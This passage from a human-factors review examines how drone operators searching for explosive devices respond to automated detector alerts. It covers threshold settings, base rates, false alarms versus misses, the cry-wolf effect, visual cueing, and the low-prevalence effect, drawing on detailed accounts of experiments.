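When four alerts in five are correct, a participant has good reason to take the next one seriously. Experiments with targets in half the trials therefore cannot show what an operator will do after dismissing several hundred alerts in a row. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about extending their result to rare events, where far more false alarms could make a weak effect much stronger. Manzey and colleagues came closer to field conditions by keeping the detector the same and varying the base rate, but even their rarest targets were about 100 times as common as the devices in the invented search.

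Base rates also affect how people search for targets that no alert has marked, so a realistic test would have to keep devices rare in unmarked areas too.

### Two-level alerts

A detector can also have two thresholds and raise a different alert at each. With both settings from the worked example, the operator would get 13 urgent alerts, of which 26% are correct, and 91 lesser ones, of which about 1% are correct. The detector still marks 4.5 of the five devices. The operator knows which alerts to open first, and in recorded imagery can leave the 91 for later or pass them to a colleague.

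The 91 lower-level alerts contain one real device on average. An operator who never opens them gets the same result as with a single high threshold, including the 1.5 missed devices. Two-level alerts therefore help only if someone has time to check the lower-level ones.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk cite research in which grading alerts this way reduced the problems people have with on-off alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tried a middle "maybe" level and found no general benefit. With the more balanced threshold, their pilots detected threats no better than with a simple alert and steered slightly worse. The results may differ partly because of how the displays presented the levels, but those pilots also had few seconds to spare, much like someone watching live video.

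### Thresholds that vary with place

A single threshold for every area makes little sense if devices are much more common in some areas than in others. The formula that Botzer and colleagues give for the best threshold, simplified to the two costs used here, is

likelihood ratio at the threshold = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (C_FA ÷ C_miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a device gets a particular score than a harmless object does. When the base rate rises, the required ratio falls, so weaker evidence is enough for an alert. With a d′ of 3.6 and a miss costing 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the best settings for three invented areas of 10,000 objects each would be:

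| Devices per 10,000 objects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Correct alerts | Devices missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.4% | 43 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 95% | 2.3% | 234 | 2% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 99% | 8.7% | 920 | 5% | 0.6 |

Using the middle setting in all three areas would miss about three devices in total. Varying the threshold by area would reduce that to about one, but raise false alarms from about 690 to 1,140. The 920 alerts in the worst area would overwhelm anyone watching live video, so a team there would have to fly more slowly, add operators or review recordings.

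Setting a threshold for each area requires knowing its base rate beforehand, and survey records can be wrong. If a team believes an area is safe, it sets a high threshold there and misses more of the devices that are present. The records then continue to show few devices, which seems to justify the high threshold. For IEDs, the base rate can also change between flights.

Lekhak and colleagues found that detectors can also lose accuracy on new terrain, so a threshold that gives a 95% hit rate in one country may give a much lower rate in another. This is a good reason to test and reset thresholds locally. No published experiment appears to have compared fixed and local thresholds in drone searches for explosive devices.

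People are not very good at setting alert thresholds, which weakens the case for letting operators use their knowledge of the local ground to adjust them. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold for a simulated fault detector, with the costs of errors and the share of faulty products given in advance. The students' settings were not optimal, whatever further information they received. Those who saw predictive values, such as the chance that an alert was correct, came closest, while those who saw hit and false-alarm rates did less well. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, add that users react strongly to false alarms and have trouble gathering the information they would need. An operator who has just dismissed 50 alerts will want to raise the threshold, even if the system then misses more devices.

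A settings screen could show the expected number of alerts, the share likely to be correct and the expected number of missed devices, but all three would depend on an estimated base rate. If the hypothetical search area held two devices instead of five, the share of correct alerts at the 1% false-alarm rate would fall from 4% to below 2%, but the operator would see almost the same number of alerts.

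## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

Moving the detector's threshold reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other, and operators adapt to the errors they see. An operator who has opened fifty false alerts will probably treat the next one differently, while one who has seen the detector miss a real device will watch the unmarked ground more closely. Most research on these two changes in behavior starts from a distinction that Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, drew in 2001.

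### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on an alert. A highly compliant drone operator drops other work at once and turns to the marked spot. Reliance means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is there. A fully reliant operator does not search unmarked ground, which frees attention for flying, navigation or the radio.

In theory each behaviour should depend on a different number. Compliance should follow the PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. Reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unmarked objects that really are harmless:

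NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, this implies that false alarms should make people less willing to act on alerts without changing how they respond when there is no alert. Misses should make people less willing to trust the absence of an alert without changing how they respond to alerts.

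When devices are rare, PPV and NPV differ greatly. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects and five devices, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has a PPV of 4% and an NPV of 99.995%. If its hit rate fell from 90% to 14%, the NPV would still be 99.96%. Because so few objects are devices, the detector is nearly always right when it gives no alert, so an operator learns almost nothing about the detector from confirming that an object without an alert is harmless.

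### Drone pilots with an unreliable aid

Wickens and colleagues tested Meyer's distinction in 2005 with 39 student pilots and a simulated drone. The pilots flew to a series of targets and reported on them, looked for small camouflaged objects in the camera image on the way, and watched gauges for aircraft faults. One group watched the gauges unaided, and the other three groups heard an alert when an automated aid detected a fault.

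One aid was always right, and the other two were 60% reliable by the researchers' count. Over ten faults, one of those two produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

The alerts concerned faults in the aircraft, not objects in the video. So the experiment shows how an aid's errors shift operators' attention between tasks, but it provides no direct evidence about recognising a bomb.

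| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First look at the gauges after an alert (unaided: after the fault) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Faults detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Camouflaged objects found under low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Viewing time spent on the camera image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
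| Viewing time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The first row is the clearest evidence for a loss of compliance. These alerts came while pilots were inspecting something in the image. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, nearly as long as pilots who had no alerts. Pilots who expected misses looked within 4 seconds, because an alert from their aid was usually genuine.

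The slow group also spent about 7.5 extra seconds examining the gauges before responding. Each fault lasted only 30 seconds, so looking late and then checking carefully could use up most of the time available. That probably explains much of the 42% detection rate, given that this group's aid had announced nine in ten faults.

Misses made pilots rely less on the aid. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no aid, and less on the camera image, where they found the fewest objects. The extra time on the gauges helped little, since they still detected far fewer faults in busy periods than the unaided group.

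The delay in looking is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the differences in finding camouflaged objects are marginal (p = 0.10). Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot met three errors of the main type. Pilots with the perfect aid also found fewer objects than unaided pilots, even though they spent more time on the image. Gaps of several percentage points in that row may therefore reflect chance differences between the pilots in each group.

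A 12-second delay would matter a great deal in live IED search, where a spot may stay on screen for only eight seconds. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the operator is already looking at the video in which the alert appears. For the same reason, misses would affect the operator differently. An operator who stops relying on the detector goes back to searching the image, which is the job anyway, but does worse at flying and other duties.

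### A simulated IED search

Guznov and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment closest to the subject. Sixty-eight people watched video from a simulated drone that flew itself along a set path for 20 minutes. The path contained IEDs and harmless boxes that looked similar, and an aid marked both with icons on a separate map. The drone stopped from time to time, and the participant reported an IED, a box or neither, then immediately received feedback on the answer.

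The aid got 15% of its suggestions wrong, or three per person. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 17 and gave each group a different kind of error. Severe errors concerned an IED, and mild errors concerned a box.

| The aid's three errors | IEDs on the path | Agreement rate | IEDs found | Objects wrongly reported as IEDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It failed to mark three IEDs | 10 | 87% | 72% | 1.0% |
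| It failed to mark three boxes | 10 | 88% | 81% | 1.6% |
| It marked three IEDs that were not there | 7 | 86% | 78% | 0.9% |
| It marked three boxes that were not there | 10 | 77% | 53% | 4.8% |

The group that saw false alarms about harmless boxes agreed with the aid least often and found the fewest IEDs, although the researchers had predicted that false alarms about IEDs would have the worst effect. The four groups did not differ in how much they trusted the aid or in the workload they reported.

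This result is strange because that group's aid marked all ten IEDs and never marked one that was absent. A participant who accepted every IED icon would have found all ten, yet the average participant found about five. Guznov and colleagues suggest that errors irrelevant to the main task can still harm it. Perhaps people who look for a marked box and find bare ground come to doubt every icon, including the correct ones. If so, a detector that also labels tyres and paint tins could weaken operators' response to its IED alerts.

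The gap between the groups could also have come from differences in the scenes they searched. The paths held either seven or ten IEDs and either seven or ten boxes, and if the IEDs in one version of the path happened to be harder to see, the gap would appear whatever the aid did. Chance differences between people are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 to 28 percentage points when scores within each group typically varied by 15 to 20 points. The results also rest on few events. One IED was worth 10 percentage points of a person's score, or 14 in the group that had only seven to find, and the whole effect on agreement came after three errors.

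The agreement rate is hard to interpret. The aid was right about 85% of the time, so someone who judged every object correctly would have agreed with it about that often. The three groups' rates of 86% to 88% are therefore compatible with good judgement but don't prove it.

The paper also contradicts itself about how reliable each group thought its aid was. In the results, participants whose aid missed IEDs gave the lowest estimate, 51%, when the true figure was 85%. The discussion repeats this, then says that the group with false box alarms gave the lowest rating, and a few sentences later says that it did not. The results section is the better source because it reports the averages and the tests.

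The group that saw false IED alarms is the most relevant to IED search, because field detectors mostly produce false alarms. Seven of the ten IED icons shown to these participants were correct. They did well, finding 78% of the IEDs and agreeing with the aid about as often as the two groups whose aid made misses. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that a few false IED alerts made people less willing to agree with the aid, but it cannot show what happens when only one alert in 25 is correct.

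### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether false alarms or misses do more damage to the operator's work. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two drone simulations with 32 and 24 participants. Participants were worse at detecting aircraft faults when the automation gave false alarms, and they did worse on their other tasks when it had misses. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent, much as Meyer's theory implies.

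Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, thought the earlier drone studies had too few errors, and measured performance on the other tasks too crudely, to show whether false alarms also reduce reliance. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. One group's aid produced 32 false alarms and no misses, while another group's produced 32 misses and no false alarms.

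The false-alarm group evidently looked at the gauge while the aid was silent, though they had no reason to because it never missed a fault. Before any alert sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. False alarms had reduced their reliance on the aid as well as their compliance with its alerts. Misses did not reduce both. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as with the perfect aid, while the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling faults from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04 against 2.61). Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are the more harmful error overall.

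They offered three possible reasons why false alarms might also affect reliance. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the miss group only 8, so the interruptions alone could have disturbed the tracking. People also notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, and annoyance at obvious errors could turn into a general belief that the aid is bad. Finally, the false-alarm group may have glanced at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

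The conclusion may not hold for IED search. Each group had only seven or eight students, and the difference in tracking error between the two faulty aids (243 versus 182) could be chance, so the evidence against false alarms comes mainly from the gauge task. More importantly, students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the faults it missed. Misses did limited harm because a person who looked at the gauge could see the fault. An IED that a detector misses may be half-hidden or only a few pixels across, and an operator who searches carefully may miss it too.

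In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006), Wickens, Dixon and Johnson also studied an aid that searched the drone image for military targets in parallel with the operator. This task is much closer to IED search than monitoring a gauge is. Dixon and colleagues say that false alarms disrupted the operator's other task at least as much as misses did, citing a 2005 report by the same three researchers on alerts for a difficult image search.

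Wiczorek and her co-authors tested whether the spillover arises only because false alarms are easier to notice. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3, which stood for a threat, in blurred images shown for two seconds. A red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") came before each image, and students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were easy to notice. Lowering the share of correct green cues from 95% to 75% did not change compliance with the red ones. But when 75% of red cues were correct instead of 95%, students did not rely on the green cues at all, although 90% of those were right in both groups. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as anything lowers their confidence.

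Other evidence, however, suggests that misses change people's behaviour more than false alarms do. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) had to fall from 90% to 70% before people's unchecked compliance dropped by about 25%. Unchecked reliance dropped by the same amount when the share of non-alarms that were correct (NPV) fell only from 98% to 93%, so people reacted far more strongly to misses. Schuler's own meta-analysis of 22 studies found that unchecked compliance rose by about 0.74 percentage points for each point of PPV, and unchecked reliance by about 0.89 for each point of NPV, but the difference between those slopes was not significant. The threshold comparison by Wickens and Colcombe also favoured the aid with more false alarms.

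The most recent experiment found a more symmetrical pattern. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Compliance was higher when the aid was prone to misses, reliance was higher when it was prone to false alarms, and trust fell by similar amounts in both cases. This supports Meyer's basic distinction but does not rule out a spillover, because false alarms could reduce reliance somewhat and still leave it higher than misses do.

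False alarms reliably reduce compliance, misses reliably reduce reliance, and false alarms sometimes reduce reliance too. Whether false alarms are worse overall depends on how an experiment weighs each kind of error. The students in Wiczorek's experiment lost ten points for either kind, but missing a bomb is far more serious than making a needless check.

False alarms may even help in IED search by making operators rely less on the aid's silence. In the gauge experiment, checking without an alert was wasted effort because the aid never missed anything. But a drone operator who distrusts the silence checks the unmarked ground, where any missed devices are. This benefit disappears if the false alarms use up the time needed for checking.

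Most of these experiments also told participants promptly when they had overlooked something, but real operators rarely find out. Misses they never learn about can't reduce their reliance on the detector. Operators in the field will therefore judge a detector mostly by its false alarms, and may keep relying on it heavily even when it misses most of the devices.

### The cry-wolf effect

Repeated false alarms can make people respond to alerts late, as the student pilots did, or ignore them altogether. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring alerts is more dangerous for a drone team because the operator dismisses a correct detection without looking at it.

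In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect was much weaker when participants could check the alarms. In two further experiments in that series, recounted by Schuler, the effect returned when the participants' other task was made harder, but not when checking was made more laborious. This suggests the effect is a greater concern for a pilot who has to judge alerts while flying than for an analyst who reviews recorded images.

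Schuler then tested what happens as people gain experience with a poor aid. In a simulated drone surveillance task, 125 students judged whether a person was present in a set of four images while also keeping a moving target centred. They could see only one display at a time. When the aid raised an alert, they could accept or ignore it without checking the images, or switch displays and check. Each student did 100 ten-second trials with an aid whose quality stayed the same.

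| Share of alerts that were correct | Ignored unseen, first 25 trials | Ignored unseen, last 25 trials | Accepted unseen, last 25 trials | Checked, last 25 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 8% | 36% | 6% | 59% |
| 33% | 5% | 28% | 18% | 54% |
| 46% | 0% | 5% | 29% | 65% |
| 57% | 5% | 7% | 53% | 40% |
| 67% | 2% | 2% | 54% | 44% |

Students with the worst aid began by checking or accepting nearly every alert. By the end, after less than half an hour of task time, they were ignoring more than a third of alerts without looking. In groups where about half or more of the alerts were correct, hardly anyone ignored alerts without looking. In all five groups, students also became more willing to trust the aid without looking when it gave no alert.

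This looks like a serious warning for IED search, where the share of correct alerts may be far below 18%. But the students' behaviour made sense under the scoring. To see why, compare the expected value of checking an alert with that of ignoring it. Let V_hit and V_CR be the points for a hit and for a correct rejection, C_miss the penalty for a miss, and C_check the cost of a check. Then

value of checking = PPV × V_hit + (1 − PPV) × V_CR − C_check

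value of ignoring = (1 − PPV) × V_CR − PPV × C_miss

The terms with V_CR cancel, so checking is better when

PPV > C_check ÷ (V_hit + C_miss)

In Schuler's task, a hit earned up to 5 points, a miss carried no penalty, and switching displays lowered the tracking score by about 4 points. Checking an alert therefore earned more points than ignoring it only when more than about 79% of alerts were correct. If a miss had lost 1,000 points, checking would have been worthwhile whenever more than 0.4% of alerts were correct, so even a detector with 4% correct alerts would have been worth checking. The experiment shows that people quickly learn to skip checks that lose more points than they earn, but it did not test whether they would also skip checks that might save a life.

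People respond differently to unreliable alarms. Schuler cites James Bliss, who reanalyzed seven studies and found that some participants ignored every alarm once half or fewer were correct. All-or-nothing responses, including accepting every alarm, were much more common among people who could not verify alarms. An average compliance rate of 50% can therefore include one operator who checks every alarm and another who no longer checks any.

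The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers, whose mistakes have consequences. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 real alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, and controllers often acted before the alert came. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

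That last detail limits how far the finding applies to drone teams. A controller is already following both aircraft on radar and can see the problem develop, so the controller often knows about it before the alert, whereas a drone operator may learn that an object exists only because the detector marked it. Also, about half of the controllers' alerts were correct, a much higher share than an IED detector is likely to achieve.

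Some air traffic control alerts have worse records. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts in the centres that handle traffic between airports. The finding that controllers kept responding concerns the other type of alert, so it does not show that they respond equally well to low-altitude warnings. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that the cry-wolf effect has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions.

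The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most harm when few alerts are correct, checking takes time away from another demanding task, and skipping a check has no visible penalty. Live drone search meets the first two conditions and often the third.

### The 70% crossover

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid must be about 70% reliable before it is more likely to help people than to hurt their performance. They combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. They gave each comparison a score, for example 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference and −1 if it significantly worsened it. A line through these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

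Designers can easily remember such a number, but later work makes it look much less certain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Instead of scoring results as significant or not, they used the size of each effect in standard deviations, which avoids treating a near miss in significance as no effect. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave the line

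effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time might help or hurt. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

A bigger weakness is that all nine comparisons in which an aid made people perform worse came from two studies described above, both by the same research group: the drone simulations of Dixon and Wickens and the gauge experiment of Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies there would be no crossover to calculate.

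Participants in those studies were also doing several tasks at once, and the aid supported one of them. In Rein's data, every comparison in which people had only one task favoured the aid, including an artificial visual search in which just 23% of the alerts were correct. The same detector could plausibly help an analyst going through recorded images, who is more like the people with one task, and hinder a pilot watching live video, who is more like the students with the joystick. However, one group's experiments with one style of task cannot prove this.

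The crossover is especially hard to apply to IED detectors because "reliability" here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including correct rejections. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they evaluated a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool's reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and below the whole interval when they counted none of those pairs.

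The effect is even stronger for IED detectors. The detector in the 10,000-object example is 99% reliable by this measure, far above any proposed crossover, even though 96% of its alerts are false. HALO has given an accuracy of around 70% for its own tool, which happens to match the crossover, but a buyer can't learn anything from that match without knowing how many harmless objects went into the calculation.

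Rein and colleagues also looked for a crossover in PPV, which would be more useful to a drone team, but found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that are correct and the benefit of an aid. Schuler found that people mostly check alerts when PPV is below about 70% and mostly accept them without checking when it is higher. For silence, the switch came at an NPV of about 60%. These estimates are rough because only three studies supplied data on checking alerts and only two on checking silence.

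If the pattern holds for IED search, operators will check most alerts, because so few are correct, and won't check most footage without alerts, because an NPV over 99.9% is far above 60%. This suits a detector that rarely misses. If the detector misses most of the devices on unfamiliar ground, operators would spend nearly all their attention on alerts while most of the devices were in footage it hadn't flagged.

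## How marks on the image steer the operator's search

Researchers call the mark that an alert places on the image a cue. A cue shows where a device might be and draws the operator's eyes there, so it affects how well the operator searches both the marked spot and the unmarked ground.

### What a cue changes

People see fine detail only near the point where they are looking, so an operator can miss a visible device by never looking at the right spot, which is called a search error. An operator can also look at the device and fail to recognize it, which is a recognition error. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of the targets radiologists missed in mammograms were in areas they never searched.

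Cues mainly prevent search errors, in which people miss a target because they never look near it. In *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025), 20 students looked for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background, sometimes with a yellow square around every letter. The squares reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that they worked mostly by drawing people's eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped. When people still missed a faint T, they had usually looked close to it.

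The same team had found earlier that the squares mainly prevent misses that a person would repeat if shown the same picture again. If an operator has a 30% chance of missing a device on each of two independent passes, the chance of missing it both times is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the operator's eyes skip the same spot every time, the chance stays at 30%. A second flight does little to prevent these repeated misses, but a mark can help.

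A real detector marks only some of the targets. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes on the screen and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80% of the lesions and to appear on 20% of the healthy images.

When a box marked a lesion correctly, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner. But the radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looked at more of the lungs. Some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity, since everyone read the images with boxes first. In a mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues discuss, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast and became more accurate. A cue therefore shortens the time to reach the marked object but not always the whole search.

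The table shows the share of images that each radiologist read correctly, first without boxes and then with them.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 lesions with a correct box | 70% → 83% | 82% → 99% | 64% → 85% |
| 12 lesions in images with no box | 58% → 67% | 67% → 17% | 42% → 58% |
| 12 healthy images with a wrong box | 100% → 92% | 58% → 17% | 100% → 83% |

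All three radiologists improved on the marked lesions. On the unmarked ones, the second radiologist fell from eight correct answers to two, while the other two gained one and two. The second radiologist was the fastest reader and looked at the smallest part of the lungs. With only three readers and twelve images, the study was too small to show how common this response is. But a test using only marked lesions would have ranked this radiologist first, and a team that tests its operators only on marked devices could make the same mistake.

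### Attentional narrowing

Attentional narrowing, or tunnelling, occurs when a cue holds a person's attention so strongly that they overlook other things in view. The classic evidence comes from *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), a report that preceded their 1999 journal article, *Target cuing in visual search*. Eight soldiers and eight civilians sat in a room and searched images of hilly terrain on the walls for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and mines. An arrow, which was never wrong, pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, then turned into a lock-on mark when the object came into view.

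On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. The device was never marked, but it stood out more from the background than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority. They found it 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank.

That gap of 19 percentage points probably overstates how much the cue narrowed attention. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, and people found marked tanks much faster than unmarked soldiers, so they had less time to notice the nuclear device in trials with a marked tank. A drone operator can keep searching after reporting an object.

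Yeh and Wickens later had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. According to *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), the less reliable cues helped less with expected targets but also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. People relied more on fully reliable cues when the scenery looked more realistic. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see. If so, operators will rely on marks most over cluttered ground, where a camera-based detector is also likely to struggle.

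A newer study, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), found almost no narrowing of attention among 40 soldiers. The soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and judged from camouflage patterns whether an approaching figure was friend or enemy. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in a window. Marking the approaching figure made little difference to whether they noticed the civilian. However, the software also marked three or four passers-by at a time, so only about one mark in four or five was on the right person. The result therefore fits the earlier finding that unreliable cues hold attention less. IED detectors produce an even larger share of false marks, so operators may not trust the marks enough to fixate on them.

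The figures from Yeh and colleagues can illustrate when marks would do more harm than good:

share of devices found = h × a + (1 − h) × u

Here h is the share of devices that the detector marks, a is the share of marked devices that the operator accepts, and u is the share of unmarked devices that the operator finds. For example, an operator might find 72% of devices without marks, but with marks accept 95% of the marked devices and find only 53% of the others. In that case, marks help only if the detector marks more than about 45% of the devices. At a hit rate of 70%, the operator finds 82% of all devices. At 14%, the lower of the two hit rates that the Binghamton team measured on new images of scatterable mines, the operator finds only 59%. The real break-even point is probably lower, because many unmarked devices have no mark nearby to draw the operator's attention away from them.

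### When one find ends the search

Satisfaction of search means stopping a search after finding one target, even though another may be present. It differs from attentional narrowing in that the operator has finished with the marked object and could look elsewhere, but doesn't. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a US Navy study of cueing under sleep loss, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) add that an operator may assume the system has marked every target.

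In the earlier road example, each spot stays on the screen for eight seconds. Suppose two devices enter the picture together and the detector marks only one, with a box that appears after one second. The operator zooms in, takes four seconds to confirm that the object is real and two more to file the report. When the operator zooms out, the second device is at the edge of the picture and will be on the screen for only one more second.

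The log would show a correct alert and a correct decision, but the disposal team would then walk up to the first device over ground that the operator had hardly looked at. Someone reviewing a recording could replay those eight seconds, but might not think to, because a device has already been found on that stretch of road.

### Why people miss rare targets

Even without marks, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) drew attention to this low-prevalence effect. The best current summary is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

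People required more evidence before reporting a target, which is like raising a detector's threshold, while their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. For a person with a d′ of 3, a shift that raised misses from 10% to 35% would reduce false alarms from about 4% to 0.5%. The effect was as large in professional searchers as in novices. The average shift is probably somewhat inflated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts.

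*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays instead to people needing an object to look more like a target before they respond to it. An operator watching live video can't stop searching early, because the picture keeps moving.

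In most of this research, 2% to 5% of images contained a target. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined much rarer targets, using a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for each kind of item, not for all illegal items combined. An operator who regularly finds shells and factory-made mines could therefore still be poor at spotting an unusual IED.

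A good detector makes this problem worse on unmarked ground. In the earlier example of five devices among 10,000 objects, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate finds nine-tenths of the devices. The unmarked objects left for the operator to search contain an average of one device per 20,000, a tenth of the original rate.

Working drone operators may still do better than the laboratory results suggest, because they get little feedback on ground they pass as clear. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. That feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. In one experiment on spotting hazards in moving road scenes, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback.

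One remedy is to insert images that contain known targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced misses in a letter search. People improved most on the kind of target that appeared most often in the inserted images. Practice on one type may therefore not carry over well to another, which is a drawback for IEDs because they vary so much.

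### Boxes, highlights, delayed cues and side lists

The usual mark is a box around the object, and research on baggage screening supports it. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared a green circle around the suspected item with a green border around the whole image. People made better use of the circle, and a more reliable aid improved their performance with the circle but hardly with the border. People who had used either aid did better after losing it than people who had never had one, so marks do not necessarily weaken search skills.

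Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested 140 people and likewise found that they detected threats faster and more accurately when a cue marked the exact place than when it only announced that the bag contained a threat. Letting people choose the type of cue did not help. A border that only signals a threat somewhere in the image would probably be even less useful in drone video, where one frame can contain far more clutter than a suitcase does.

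Operators can also rely too heavily on a box. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) raise this concern about headset cues in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, after an experiment in which 56 people searched for one object among 48. NLR's *Automatic object detection for counter-improvised explosive devices* demonstrates a NATO-funded system that shows an IED search team cues through a HoloLens headset.

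Marks can also make the object harder to judge. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, people identified tanks and soldiers less accurately when symbols lay over the scene than when the symbols stayed at a fixed place on the display. A box with a clear margin around the object, or a key the operator can press to hide the box, would leave more of the object visible.

Graded highlighting replaces the hard outline with a soft glow, which can be stronger where the detector is more certain. The glow covers less of the picture, but is easy to overlook when faint. Earlier studies of still-image search favoured soft highlighting over hard outlines. The 40 soldiers with headsets performed about equally well with both, although with the outline they let the approaching figure come about two metres closer before deciding. They also liked the glow less. All their highlights were equally strong, so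 the experiment did not test whether showing uncertainty helps.

A system can also hold back its marks until the operator has searched the image. The operator then searches all the ground without being drawn to the detector's choices, and the marks provide a second check. Radiologists call this second-reader use. Matsumoto and colleagues say that its measured effects on accuracy and reading time vary too much between studies to give a consistent picture. Second-reader use adds time to every image. An analyst working from recordings may have that time, but in live video the object may have left the screen before its mark appears.

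A side list leaves the main picture clear and puts a cropped image of each suspected object beside it. The crops stay available after the drone has passed, and the operator can open the highest-scoring ones first. But the operator has to look away from the video to check the list, and a tight crop removes the surroundings that might explain a dark shape.

No published experiment appears to have compared such a list with boxes in a search for explosive devices. The nearest evidence is *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, which found that people searched more accurately when they saw an image as a quick succession of pieces. That supports showing an operator the whole scene piece by piece, but a side list contains only what the detector picked out, so it doesn't help the operator find devices the detector missed.

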